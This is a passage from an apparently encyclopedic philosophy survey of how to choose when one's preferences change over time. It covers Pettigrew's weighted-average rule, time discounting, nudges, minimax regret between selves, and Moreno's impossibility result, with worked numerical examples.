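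Later selves can also act. Fernando's retired self can't undo the form, but many decisions are easier to reverse. If the woman could change how she used her field, she could leave it wild when young, farm it in middle age and build on it when old. Each self would then have its first choice while it lasted, and she wouldn't need a vote.

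## Averaging the utilities of past, present and future selves

Voting ignores how strongly each self cares, so Pettigrew combines the selves' utilities instead of their rankings. Under his *Aggregate Utility Solution*, people should rate each option using their present beliefs and a weighted average of their past, present and future selves' utilities. This assumes they can put these utilities on a common scale.

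### How the rule works

The value of an option *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ Cr(*z*|*a*) × [Σ *w*ₜ × *u*ₜ(*a*, *z*)],

where the first sum covers every possible outcome *z*, and the second covers every time *t* at which the person exists. The other symbols have these meanings:

- Cr(*z*|*a*) is the person's present *credence*, or degree of belief, that *z* will happen if they choose *a*.
- *u*ₜ(*a*, *z*) is the utility that the self at time *t* gives to choosing *a* with the outcome *z*.
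- *w*ₜ is the weight of that self. No weight is negative, and the weights add up to 1.

The person should choose the option with the highest V. Each outcome has to specify what the person will want at each time, as well as what happens around them.

To apply the rule to Fernando, suppose that he now feels more strongly about charity than in the earlier examples:

| | Charity | Family |
|---|---|---|
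| Present self | 10 | 4 |
| Retired self | 2 | 9 |

If his present self has weight *w* and his retired self has weight 1 − *w*, charity scores 10*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 8*w*, and family scores 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 5*w*. Charity scores higher only if *w* is above 7/13, or about 0.54. With equal weights, family scores higher, by 6.5 to 6. If his present utilities were 8 for charity and 6 for family, as before, *w* would have to be above 7/9, or about 0.78.

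Fernando may not be certain that his values will change. Suppose he weights both selves equally, and his retired self will also assign charity a utility of 10 and family 4 if his values stay the same. If *q* is his credence that they will change, charity is worth 6*q* + 10(1 − *q*) and family is worth 6.5*q* + 4(1 − *q*). Charity wins if *q* is below 12/13, so an 8 per cent chance of keeping his present values is enough for him to opt in.

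Fernando may also be unable to say exactly how strong his later preference will be. One of Pettigrew's suggestions is to average each set of utilities that Fernando considers possible. For example, if the retired Fernando will prefer family by somewhere between 5 and 9, the weight his present self needs for charity to win ranges from just over 5/11 to just over 3/5, depending on the estimate. A weight of 0.65 favours charity on every estimate, but a weight of 0.5 favours charity on some and family on others.

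### When the choice changes the selves

If different choices would produce different selves, the average for each outcome includes only the selves who would exist in it. Suppose Aneri now gives police work a utility of 3 and conservation work a utility of 5. If she joins the police, she will come to give police work 10, but if she chooses conservation, her utilities won't change. The utility she would give conservation as a police officer is left out, because that self wouldn't exist if she chose conservation. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has weight 1 − *w*, conservation is worth 5 and police work is worth 3*w* + 10(1 − *w*), which is more than 5 if *w* is below 5/7.

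This resembles the diagonal, a method Bykvist defended for comparing possible lives. But Bykvist assumed that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each life. Here, Aneri's present self exists in both futures, so her present utilities count when evaluating both careers.

Like the diagonal, the rule can recommend an option even when the person will prefer the alternative whichever they choose. Pettigrew imagines a café with two menus. The first serves lemon sorbet, after a pill that makes diners love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The second serves chocolate ice cream, after a pill that makes them hate ice cream and hate sorbet slightly more. Diners will prefer the ice cream either way, but they should clearly choose the first menu, because they will love what they eat.

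Giving weight to the present self's utilities also helps explain what is wrong with some "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning. In another of Pettigrew's cases, Deborah has a virus, and any child she conceives now will have a very high risk of an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no risk. Whichever child she has, she will love that child and be glad she didn't have the other. Her later utilities are equally high in both cases, so her present preference for waiting determines the choice.

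### Averaging conclusions or averaging reasons

There are two ways to average when people differ in both beliefs and utilities. The *ex ante* method averages each person's expected utility for an option. The *ex post* method averages their beliefs and utilities separately, then combines the two averages.

These methods can give different results. In Pettigrew's example, a couple, Isaak and Jeremy, are choosing between two restaurants, Silvio's and Thai Garden. Two menus are possible. On the first, Silvio's has baked ziti and Thai Garden has chicken curry, and on the second, Silvio's has meatballs and Thai Garden has vegetable curry.

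| | Isaak | Jeremy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in the first menu | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Silvio's, first menu | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Silvio's, second menu | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Thai Garden, first menu | 10 | 3 | 6.5 |
| Thai Garden, second menu | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |

Isaak prefers Silvio's to Thai Garden by 2.1 to 1.9, and Jeremy prefers it by 3.7 to 2.9. Any ex ante average must therefore rank Silvio's higher. But with equal weights, the ex post method gives Silvio's 0.5 × 3.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 2.5 and Thai Garden 0.5 × 6.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 4, so it ranks Thai Garden higher even though both of them prefer Silvio's.

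Pettigrew accepts this because Isaak and Jeremy's agreement is superficial, like that of the two selves who want to retire to the same village for conflicting reasons. Isaak would love the chicken curry but doubts that it is on the menu, while Jeremy expects it to be on the menu but doesn't much like it. Pettigrew compares them with two historians working in different archives. Each has found one of two documents that would together prove a theory, but doubts that the other document exists and so thinks the theory is improbable. Averaging their opinions would preserve this agreement, even though their combined evidence would prove the theory.

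For a single person's selves, Pettigrew keeps the ex post method but uses only the present self's beliefs. He argues that rational present beliefs already take account of what the person's past and future beliefs reveal about the world. All the selves also aim to believe what is true, so none can complain if the present self uses its best estimate. But their values differ, so a self could complain if the present self ignored its values.

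This change makes the result easier to accept. Suppose Isaak and Jeremy were the present and future selves of one person, with equal weights. On Isaak's beliefs, Thai Garden wins by 2 to 1.7, although both selves prefer Silvio's on their own beliefs. But Jeremy prefers Silvio's only because of a belief that Isaak rejects. On Isaak's beliefs, Jeremy's utilities favour Thai Garden by 2.1 to 1.3. If all the selves preferred the same option after adopting the present self's beliefs, and their weights were the same in every outcome, the rule would favour that option too.

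Matthias Hild found a further problem with ex post averaging. Its answer can depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. In Pettigrew's illustration, Maura and Noni may go to see a film called *Washington*, which is either a biopic or a political drama. They like different kinds of film. Each gives a utility of 3 to their preferred kind and −5 to the other, and each is 75 per cent confident that the film is their preferred kind. Going is therefore worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1 to each of them, and staying at home is worth 0, so if they average these values, they should go. But if they average their utilities for each kind of film, both kinds get (3 − 5)/2 = −1, and they should stay at home.

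Pettigrew's answer is to describe outcomes in so much detail that adding more wouldn't change any self's utilities. This is demanding, because people would have to anticipate everything their later selves might care about. But Pettigrew proves that the level of detail makes no difference if people are certain how their utilities will develop and expect no new evidence.

### The argument for weighted averages

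Pettigrew argues that a combined set of utilities should be no further from the selves' own utilities than it has to be. He calls this the *principle of minimal mutilation*. We can plot Fernando's present utilities on a graph at (10, 4) and his later ones at (2, 9). The weighted averages are the points on the straight line between them. If he took the higher utility for each option, he would get (10, 9), which is 5 units from his present utilities and 8 from his later ones. A weighted average with three quarters of the weight on his present self gives (8, 5.25), which is closer to both, at about 2.4 and 7.1 units.

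In general, for any combination that isn't a weighted average, some weighted average is closer to every self, but no alternative to a weighted average is closer to every self than it is. This result relies on measuring distance as in ordinary geometry, a measure Pettigrew derives from five conditions. One is that two people get no closer or further apart by forming the same attitude to something new. Another is that if two people rank a pair of items in the same order, swapping one person's utilities for the two items moves the people further apart.

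Pettigrew admits that an argument of this kind can't settle the matter alone, because every method of aggregation lacks some attractive feature. He therefore checks weighted averages against versions of Arrow's conditions. Weighted averages preserve unanimous comparisons of utility, and no self is a dictator unless it has all the weight. They also satisfy independence if the person sets the weights without looking at the utilities.

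The principle is a good test of whether an average fairly summarizes the selves' utilities, but a self may care more about the decision than the summary. Utilities of (20, 0) would lead to the choice the present Fernando wants, even though they would summarize his values poorly. The principle also doesn't determine which weights to use.

### Giving less weight to distant selves

Most people prefer to get good things sooner. The worry that they won't live to enjoy them later can explain only part of this preference. Pettigrew points out that someone who preferred one block of chocolate today to two in a week only because of this worry would have to think they had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week.

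Parfit (1982) offered a different justification in *Personal Identity and Rationality*. He argued that "Classical Prudence", which requires equal concern for all parts of one's future, is indefensible on the correct view of personal identity. People usually share more memories, beliefs and hopes with the person they will be next year than with the person they will be in thirty years. Parfit thought that this weaker *psychological connectedness*, and not the passage of time itself, could justify caring less about the distant future. Pettigrew uses the same idea to set weights, so Fernando may give his retired self less weight if he expects to have little in common with that self.

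Whether such a bias is rational remains controversial. Podgorski (2025) says in *Rationality and Time Bias* that it is surprisingly hard to justify the common belief that some ways of caring about time are rational and others aren't.

### How discounting can lead to exploitation

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, objects that Parfit's argument supports only a kind of discounting that makes people exploitable. To see why, suppose that a woman cares only about chocolate, eats it on the day she gets it, and enjoys every block equally. Let D(*t*, *t*′) be the number of blocks at time *t* that she considers as good as one block at a later time *t*′. Three conditions on D matter here:

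- *Stationarity*: the discount for a given delay is the same whatever the date. If a block tomorrow is worth half a block today, this is true every day.
- *Delay consistency*: at any one time, an extra day's delay reduces the value of a block by the same proportion, whether the block is due soon or years from now.
- *Time consistency*: the rate at which she would exchange chocolate on one future day for chocolate on another stays the same as those days approach.

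Stationarity combined with either of the other conditions implies *exponential* discounting, D(*t*, *t*′) = β^(*t*′ − *t*), where β is a constant. The economist Robert Strotz showed in 1955 that people who violate time consistency can be exploited by a series of choices that leaves them with less than they could have had.

Connectedness doesn't decline exponentially. People lose many passing thoughts and memories within an hour, but a year from now, one more hour will make almost no difference. If the woman's discounting follows her connectedness, it will be steep at first and then level off. Suppose that on any day, a block tomorrow counts as 0.5 of a block today, and a block in two days counts as 0.4. She is due to receive ten blocks on Tuesday and ten on Wednesday:

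| | Tuesday's blocks | Wednesday's blocks |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 10 |
| After an exchange on Monday | 4 | 18 |
| After an exchange on Tuesday | 9 | 9 |

On Monday, she trades six of Tuesday's blocks, worth 3 to her, for eight more on Wednesday, worth 3.2. On Tuesday, she trades nine of Wednesday's blocks, now worth 4.5, for five to eat at once. She makes both trades willingly and ends up with one block fewer on each day.

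Ahmed concludes that this kind of discounting is irrational. In reply, Pettigrew first denies that rationality requires stationarity. Someone who starts a new job or has a child today will remember the day vividly tomorrow, and so may be more closely connected to tomorrow's self than they would be after an ordinary day. But he admits that some people's days are all alike, and that these people would satisfy stationarity and still be exploitable.

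His main reply is that exploitable preferences needn't be irrational. Anyone whose preferences change is exploitable. Someone who in the morning prefers a ticket for *Hamilton*, and in the afternoon prefers one for *In the Heights*, might pay a little to get the *Hamilton* ticket and then pay again to swap it for the other, which they could have had for free. But they may never face both choices, and no other set of preferences would serve them better in every situation. If they had preferred *In the Heights* all day, they would have chosen worse, by their actual morning preferences, whenever they had to choose in the morning and couldn't swap later.

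Pettigrew compares this with an argument about beliefs. People whose credences break the laws of probability can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Some other set of credences would do better on average over all the bets they might face, which is a good reason to think their own are irrational. But that argument relies on a single set of utilities for evaluating every bet, which people whose preferences change don't have.

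This is convincing for the theatre tickets, but less so for the chocolate. On both Monday and Tuesday, the woman prefers ten blocks a day to nine, so her selves do share a standard by which she has done badly. If she foresaw both exchanges, she would have a good reason to bind herself to the original arrangement, even if her discounting wasn't irrational.

### Weights that keep a plan consistent

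The Aggregate Utility Solution can itself cause people to change their minds. Suppose that Fernando always gives a weight of 0.7 to whichever self is choosing and 0.3 to the other:

| | Charity | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing now | 7.6 | 5.5 |
| Choosing in retirement | 4.4 | 7.5 |

He would opt in now and would opt out in retirement if he could, although he would be following the same policy both times.

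Exponential discounting wouldn't necessarily prevent this. It keeps the relative weights of any two *future* selves constant, but the present Fernando will be a past self by the time he retires. In the chocolate case this doesn't matter, because the woman can't exchange chocolate she has already eaten. Fernando will keep to his plan if his beliefs, his selves' utilities and the weight each self gets stay the same whichever self is choosing. He would also keep to it if the weights changed, as long as his younger self's weight stayed above 7/13.

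Pettigrew thinks the only principled way to fix the weights permanently is to make them all equal, and he has two objections to that. One resembles Peter Railton's worry that utilitarianism can alienate people from their own concerns. If people had to give their selves fifty years in the past or future as much weight as their present selves, their decisions might no longer seem like their own.

He calls the other the *Stoic objection*, which is that equal weights can favour adapting to a bad society over improving it. Suppose a person has one past, one present and one future self. If they become an activist, all three selves give the improved society a utility of 6. If they do nothing, their past and present selves give the unimproved society 5, but their future self comes to accept it and gives it 9. Doing nothing then has the higher average, 6.33 to 6. Pettigrew would give no weight to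 a future self who came to value oppression, but he thinks something is also wrong in milder cases, where people "sell out" by giving up their values for others that are easier to satisfy.

### Giving more weight to similar values

Pettigrew therefore suggests that, other things being equal, a self should have more weight the closer its utilities are to the present self's. Only utilities for the decision's possible outcomes count. Because weight can depend on similarity of values, Pettigrew says Fernando may give his retired self less weight and opt in.

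Pettigrew sees another advantage in making the weights depend on shared values as well as shared memories and beliefs: a self then loses weight as its preferences become more extreme. Without this, a retired self with extreme enough preferences would always win. But the proposal protects Fernando's choice only if the weight falls fast enough to offset the growing strength of the preference, and Pettigrew doesn't give a formula for the weights.

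The weights also depend on how distance is measured. Pettigrew suggests using the geometrical measure from his argument for averages. By this measure, a later self who gave charity 18 and family 4 and one who gave charity 2 and family 4 would both be 8 units from the present Fernando. They would get the same weight, even though the first values charity more than he does now and the second values it less. Because weights set by similarity depend on the utilities, the rule may no longer satisfy independence.

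### Objections from reviewers

*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri 2022) argues that the theory gives less practical guidance than promised. Rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so the rule can support either of Fernando's options. Any guidance must therefore come from Pettigrew's account of which weights are reasonable. Burri tests this account with Fernanda, whose values change in the opposite direction. She now wants to spend a tenth of her pension on quirky portraits, but in retirement she will want to give it to charity. If closeness to present values decides the weights, she should commit the money to portraits. But Burri thinks one could reasonably argue that her later self should have more weight because its values are morally better. The theory can accommodate this and many other considerations, but it provides no way to balance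 them.

*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes some obligations that narrow the choice of weights. People should give every self some weight, unless they find its values morally abhorrent. They may also have to give significant weight to the future selves whom the decision will affect most. Fernando has a reason to give his retired self more weight, because it will live with the result, and a reason to give it less, because its values are very different from his present ones. His choice depends on whether his present self has more than 7/13 of the weight, and these considerations are too vague to settle that.

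One could also object that the original problem returns, because Fernando's selves may disagree about the weights as well as about the money. Pettigrew replies that people who choose on behalf of others have to consider everyone's interests, but not what weights the others would have used. That stops the regress, but it lets the present self alone set the weights.

Strohmaier (2021), in a review for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, suggests that *higher-order* utilities, those about which utilities to have, deserve more discussion than Pettigrew gives them. Pettigrew gives the example of Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking with friends is a waste of time, but would like to value frivolity a little more. In Pettigrew's formal version of the rule, each self rates only what happens in the world outside the person, so the average does not directly include Giang's wish about his own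 values.

Pettigrew also leaves open what to do when one option would produce more selves than another. If the weights always add up to 1, extending a good life can make it worse. Five equal periods worth 8 each average 8, but adding a sixth worth 7 lowers the average to about 7.8. Pettigrew acknowledges that the same problem makes average utilitarianism implausible.

### Judging nudges that change people's values

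Governments sometimes *nudge* people by changing how they present a choice without removing any options, for example by listing healthy food first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge afterwards, under ideal conditions, that it had made them better off. L. A. Paul and Sunstein pointed out that a nudge towards parenthood might change people's values and so produce the approval that is supposed to justify it.

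An obvious remedy is to require approval both before and after the nudge. Pettigrew argues that this still isn't enough if we go by what people prefer at each time. He gives these utilities for two people who are thinking about adopting a child:

| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| First person, before deciding | 12 | 8 |
| First person, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Second person, before deciding | 120 | 128 |
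| Second person, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Neither person's values will change if they don't adopt. The second person would prefer to be a parent both before and after adopting, so the nudge would pass the two-part test. But they would go from a life they value greatly to one they value very little.

Pettigrew therefore asks whether the nudged option has the higher weighted average both before and after the decision. Suppose each person gives three quarters of the weight to their current self. Before the decision, adopting is worth 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99 to the second person, compared with 120 for staying child-free, so the nudge is illegitimate. For the first person, adopting is worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, compared with 12 for staying child-free. Adopting also has the higher average after they adopt, so the nudge is legitimate.

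The result for the second person is attractive, but the result for the first is surprising. The original objection to Thaler and Sunstein's test was that it allowed nudges like this one, towards a life that the person doesn't currently want. Pettigrew can say that the person's own choice of weights now justifies the nudge. But the parent's utility of 128 is so high that, before the decision, adoption has the higher average if the future self gets more than a thirtieth of the weight. The test could therefore permit a government to steer people towards adoption even if they would never choose it on their present values.

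Governments would also have to find out what weights people use. Pettigrew thinks they could learn something from what people say and from their past choices. If someone hasn't settled on any weights, he would allow a government to nudge that person only if there is strong evidence that the weights the person would choose support the nudge.

The same difficulty arises with a more ordinary nudge, to raise someone's monthly pension contribution from £140 to £200. Whether the person would approve depends on how much weight they give to their retired self. If officials think this weight is irrationally low, but the person has considered the arguments and still disagrees, Pettigrew thinks the officials should respect the person's view and not nudge them.

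## Terms that every self could accept

Maximizing a total or an average can leave one self with very little if the others gain enough. Some philosophers instead look for a principle that all of a person's selves could agree to if none of them knew which self it was.

### Bruckner's agreement between selves

John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose to settle conflicts between them if a "veil of ignorance" hid who they would be in their society. In *Prudence and justice* (2004), Bruckner applies this method to principles of prudence, which settle conflicts between what a person prefers now and what they will prefer later. Bruckner argues that an imagined agreement can support both kinds of principle.

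The parties to the agreement are the person's selves at different times. They reach it in a "pre-prudential" situation, in which they cannot yet appeal to any principle of prudence. As Viganò (2023) explains in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, each party wants the principle that best secures its own interests. It knows general facts about human nature, but not what it will prefer, when it will exist or what plans the person could follow. It therefore can't favour its own period or tastes. Each party also wants to avoid regret over losses to the person's earlier and later selves.

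Bruckner concludes that prudence requires *minimax regret*, which means choosing the action that minimizes the largest regret any self would have. This rule suits the parties because any of them could turn out to be the self with the most to regret.

### When protecting one self lowers the total

A simpler rule, *maximin*, picks the option that is best for whichever self does worst under it. Suppose that Fernando has the stronger preferences from the last section, and holds the first set for thirty years and the second for twenty. A self's loss is how much less it gets than it would have got from the other option:

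| | Present self (30 years) | Retired self (20 years) | Lowest utility | Largest loss | Total over 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | 10 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 340 |
| Family | 4 | 9 | 4 | 6 | 300 |

Maximin favours his family, by 4 to 2. So does *minimax loss*, which makes the largest loss as small as possible, but the total favours charity.

Minimax loss can give odd results because it treats each self's loss separately. In a preprint of *The (Im)possibility of Prudence*, Moreno compares a life with well-being of 1, 1 and 30 in its three periods with one of 20, 20 and 10. The largest loss is 19 in the first life and 20 in the second, so minimax loss picks the first, although the second is much better in two of the three periods. Bruckner's rule avoids this because each self also regrets the other selves' losses, giving less weight to those further away in time. If the weight halves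 with each period of distance, the largest regret is 28.5 in the first life and 20 in the second, so the rule picks the second.

Fernando's choice also depends on how much his selves care about each other. Suppose each year is a separate self. If a loss counts half as much for each year of distance, the largest regret is about 21 if he chooses charity and 18 if he chooses his family, so he should choose his family. If it counts nine tenths as much, the figures are about 87 and 91, and he should choose charity. If distance makes no difference, every self regrets the whole loss, which is 7 × 20 = 140 for charity and 6 × 30 = 180 for family. This illustrates a result of Bruckner's that Viganò reports: the more people care about their earlier and later selves, the closer minimax regret comes to maximising the expected total. The agreement therefore gives the worst-served self special protection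 only if the selves care fairly little about each other.

The parties' caution is also open to question, because a party that thought it was equally likely to be any of the selves might prefer the highest average. In Adam Cureton's similar agreement, the chooser maximises a weighted average, provided that every self gets a basic minimum. Cureton designed it for people who suddenly lose the values they identified with, for example after a severe disability. The chooser knows which selves each plan of life would produce, but not which one it will be. With a minimum of 3, Fernando would have to choose his family, but with a minimum of 2, he could choose charity. The principle the selves agree on therefore depends on what we assume about them, and we would have to defend those assumptions too.

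Viganò objects that real people know much less about their future selves than Cureton's chooser does, and more about their present selves. Viganò proposes that people protect what any later self would need to pursue its own principles, such as health, education and a sufficient income. A young athlete can train for a professional career, for instance, but should also get an education that would allow a different one. The athlete can do this without predicting what they will want. But the proposal probably leaves Fernando free to choose either option, because losing a tenth of his pension payments is unlikely to threaten any of these needs.

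### Whether later gains compensate for earlier losses

A common objection to maximising total well-being across different people is that one person may suffer so that another can gain more, and get nothing in return. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, argues that this objection doesn't apply within a life, because the person who makes the sacrifice also gets the benefit. Suppose a student can have either one hard year at a well-being level of 2 followed by forty years at 9, or forty-one years at 3. Maximin rejects the hard year because 2 is less than 3. But the student will enjoy the forty good years, so it is difficult to see the hard year as an injustice. Minimax regret does better because it accepts the hard year, which involves a loss of only 1, while avoiding it loses 6 in every later year.

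A critic could reply that the student's present self gets nothing from what happens to later selves. Brink answers that if we treat each year's self as separate, we have no reason not to keep dividing the person until we reach single moments, and a moment is too short to receive compensation. Longer stretches of life overlap, so each moment belongs to indefinitely many of them, and it is unclear which one we should compensate. Brink compares these stretches to the strands of a rope and thinks the whole person, like the whole rope, is the most natural thing to consider.

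This is a good answer when the selves agree about what is good for them, as they usually do about pain, but it is less convincing when they don't. Young Fernando may not think that money for his children makes up for the failure of his charitable plans, even though he will think so later. Viganò also worries that if we treat the whole person as the unit, any harm to a later self's ability to run its own life looks like one more sacrifice that other periods can repay. The possibility of compensation weakens the worst-off self's complaint but may not always remove it.

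### Huckfeldt's doubt about a universal standard

Vaughn Huckfeldt doubts that there is one standard of prudence for everyone. On his view, as Moreno describes it, persisting through time doesn't oblige people to care about their future stages. Prudence depends instead on personal commitments, so one person might be committed to maximising the total and another to protecting the self who does worst.

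Moreno replies by describing someone who now wants all their future stages to have negative well-being. Even if this wish is rational, their life will go better for them if they don't make themselves suffer. We also need some standard that doesn't depend on such wishes when we choose for another person. These points show that commitments don't settle everything, but Moreno accepts that they don't prove there is a complete ranking of lives. Huckfeldt could agree that misery is bad for everyone and still let Fernando's commitments decide between a higher total and a better result for the worst-served self.

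### Totals and averages when lives differ in length

If two lives are equally long, the one with the higher total also has the higher average. When they aren't, the rules can conflict. Bricker uses the case of a man with incurable cancer who can die at fifty or live to fifty-one, with a final year of severe mental and physical decline. The man has always thought that living through such a year would be worthless. Suppose that at every age, in either life, he gives the longer life a utility of 100 and the shorter one 101:

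| | Years | Utility at each age | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer life | 51 | 100 | 5,100 | 100 |
| Shorter life | 50 | 101 | 5,050 | 101 |

The total favours the longer life, although he prefers the shorter one at every age. Bricker thinks this happens because the bad final year keeps "scoring points" from the person's earlier successes, so Bricker uses the average instead.

Moreno objects that Bricker's average can fall when good periods are added, a problem that Pettigrew's rule shares. For example, a life with one period at 100 and then ten at 5 averages about 13.6, less than a life of one period at 90. This objection is serious if the numbers measure well-being in each period, but in Bricker's theory they measure how each self rates the whole life. People who are glad to have a long life could rate that life above 90 even during a dull period.

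### An impossibility result for stages of a life

Population ethics compares populations that differ in size and in how well off their members are. Moreno (2025), in the published version of *The (im)possibility of prudence*, adapts a theorem from that field, due to Gustaf Arrhenius, by replacing people with stages of one life. The stages are equally long, and each has a level of well-being, with zero as the neutral point. The theorem uses these conditions:

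- *Transitivity*: if one life is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Egalitarian Dominance*: if two lives are equally long and each stays at one level throughout, the life at the higher level is better.
- *Dominance Addition*: raising the level of every stage and adding further good stages doesn't make a life worse.
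- *General Non-Elitism*: if one stage drops by one unit, raising enough worse-off stages to its new level can make up for the drop.
- *General Non-Extreme Priority*: if one stage drops by one unit, raising enough other stages from barely good to superb can make up for the drop.
- *Non-Repugnance*: barely good stages can't always make up for severe suffering and the loss of a superb life, however many of them there are.

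No way of ranking lives satisfies all six. The proof builds a chain of lives, each at least as good as the one before. In this illustration, 100 and above is superb and −100 is agony:

| Life | First stretch | Second stretch | Third stretch | Fourth stretch | Condition used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – | – | – |
| 2 | 101 | – | – | – | Egalitarian Dominance |
| 3 | 102 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dominance Addition |
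| 4 | 102 | −100 | 102 | 1 | General Non-Extreme Priority |
| 5 | 3 | −100 | 3 | 3 | General Non-Elitism |

The last two steps apply their conditions repeatedly, one unit and one stage at a time, and the third and fourth stretches must be long enough to make up for all the drops. By Transitivity, the fifth life is better than the first. Since we can build such a chain from any superb life and any period of agony, this contradicts Non-Repugnance. Arrow's theorem applies to rules that use only rankings, but this result holds even if we can compare levels of well-being exactly.

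### Four ways out

In the preprint, Moreno considers four theories, each of which gives up one condition:

| Theory | Condition it gives up | Effect on the ranking | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Non-Repugnance | Complete and transitive | Later good can compensate for any suffering |
| Minimax Regret | Transitivity | Can go in circles | Selves regret each other's losses |
| Lexical Threshold View | General Non-Elitism | Leaves some lives incomparable | Important well-being differs in kind from trivial well-being |
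| Negative Lexicality View | General Non-Extreme Priority | Leaves some lives incomparable | Unbearable suffering differs in kind from everything else |

*Totalism* ranks lives by their total well-being. It therefore ranks a life of three periods at 1,000 below one with three periods at −1,000 followed by more than 2,000 barely good periods at 3. This may seem less objectionable than it would if different people were involved, because the person who suffers also gets the long life. Moreno suspects that this is partly because we value living longer. If each period lasts a million years, both lives are very long, and the barely good periods don't seem nearly enough to make up for three million years of agony. Moreno admits that we may not be able to trust our intuitions about such lengths of time. Even so, Brink's point about compensation shows only that the same person gets the later benefits,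 which may still be too small.

Minimax Regret can rank lives in a circle even when they are equally long. Suppose three lives have levels of (0, 1, 3), (1, 3, 0) and (3, 0, 1). The largest loss from choosing the first over the second is 2, and the largest loss from choosing the second over the first is 3, so the first is better. Likewise, the second is better than the third, and the third is better than the first. The circle remains if we also count each self's regret for other selves' losses, halving it for each period between them.

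Moreno extends the rule to lives of different lengths by counting periods a person doesn't live through as zero. Otherwise, one period at 100 would be as good as many. But with the same halving, the rule then ranks a single period at 452 above a period at 1 followed by any number of periods at 150. This is because no self's regret about the missed periods reaches 450, however many there are, while the first self of the longer life loses 451.

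The *Lexical Threshold View* adapts a theory that Jacob Nebel proposed for populations. On this view, if one life exceeds another by enough important well-being, no amount of trivial well-being can make up the difference. Suppose important well-being begins at 50. A life with one period at 50 and the rest at 1 may then be better than a life spent entirely at 49, however long both lives are. Depending on where we set the thresholds, the two lives may instead be incomparable, which is easier to accept. The view can also rank a short, superb life above an endless, fairly happy one.

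Moreno's own proposal, the *Negative Lexicality View*, has a threshold only for unbearable suffering. Enough extra unbearable suffering makes a life worse whatever else it contains, but otherwise the person can add up good and bad periods. A long, decent life can therefore be better than a short, superb one. The difficulty arises just above the threshold. If unbearable suffering begins at −50, a life with one period at −49 followed by many at 1 may not be worse than a life with one at −50 followed by equally many at 1,000.

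Moreno doesn't choose between the four theories, but thinks the Negative Lexicality View best respects both the value of long lives and the badness of torture. The published version keeps the other three theories but replaces Minimax Regret with critical-level views and limited aggregation. On a critical-level view, an extra period improves a life only if the period is above some positive level. This blocks the third life in the chain, but it means adding good periods can make a life worse. Limited aggregation restricts when many small gains can outweigh a large loss.

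### From levels of well-being to preferences

The theorem is about levels of well-being at different times, so it can apply even to someone whose preferences never change. To apply it to changing preferences, we need to turn them into a level of well-being for each period. The diagonal rule does this, but we also need a common unit and a common zero for all the selves, since the theorem's conditions distinguish good periods from bad ones.

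If we also count attitudes about other times, which the diagonal leaves out, adding a period can change the levels of the existing periods. In Nagel's case, adding old age lowers the young self's level from 10 to 5, because that self dislikes the quiet years to come. The proof assumes that we can set each stage's level independently, so we would have to show that some possible set of preferences could produce every life in the chain.

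Fernando's choice doesn't raise this problem, because signing the form won't affect how long he lives. It would if he could spend the money on medical treatment that gave him a few more years.

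## Preferences that keep reversing

Fernando's preferences about his pension will change only once, but other people's preferences go back and forth. Someone may want to live in the city every winter and in the country every summer, or accept medical treatment in some months and refuse it in others.

### Four kinds of reversal

A *single lasting change*, like Fernando's, divides a life into two periods with different preferences. In a *regular alternation*, preferences switch back and forth on a schedule that doesn't depend on what the person does. For example, a person might want to leave the city every April, wherever they spent the winter.

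In other cases, getting what one wanted causes the reversal, as it does for Forrester's woman, who always longs for wherever she isn't living. Mariqueo-Russell calls things that disappoint people as soon as they get them "Dead Sea apples". Concurrentists can say that in these cases the desire ends just before its object arrives, so the person never benefits. In a more complicated example from Pettigrew, Cheragh has been planning a great novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards, so the finished book would fall short of them and she would wish she hadn't written it. But if she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the novel would have met them, and wish she had written it.

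Preferences can also waver at random, like those of Laguzzi's undecided voter, whose constant switching gives no clear answer about how to vote.

Someone who moves house twice a year could have any of these repeating patterns. They could find out which by staying in one place for a year. If the wish to move comes and goes in the usual months, it follows the calendar. If the wish never goes away, the moves were probably causing the reversals. In that case moving doesn't help and isn't worth paying for, because they never want to be where they live.

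### Why repetition matters

When a person's preference changes once, there is at least some case for treating the later preference as their mature view. That case fails when the preference alternates regularly, because which preference comes last depends only on the month in which the person dies. Someone who has alternated on a yearly cycle since twenty will, by forty, have held each preference about twenty times, with the same chance in each phase to learn from the other.

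Repeated reversals also make it harder to discount a preference because it is past. In January, the person's wish for the country is one they had last summer and will have again next summer. Brandt's thesis that past preferences have no weight makes little difference here, because the same wish also counts as a future one.

When preferences keep reversing, it is less clear how many selves a person has. If a self lasts only until the next change, this person has two new selves every year. If each self gets one vote, a life that began and ended in a city phase would have one more city self than country selves, and that extra vote would decide where to live. It seems more sensible to say that the person has two *standing preferences*, each of which returns in the same form after a break.

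### The city and the country

Suppose that for seven months of every year a person wants to live in the city, with a strength of 2, and for the other five they want to live in the country, with a strength of 3. They score 2 for each month they live in the city while wanting to, 3 for each month they live in the country while wanting to, and nothing for any other month.

If only duration counts, they should live in the city, which they prefer for 7 months of the year, compared with 5 for the country. Multiplying strength by duration favours the country instead, because living there all year scores 5 × 3 = 15, while living in the city all year scores 7 × 2 = 14. But the city would win if they had overestimated the strength of their wish for the country by more than about 7 per cent.

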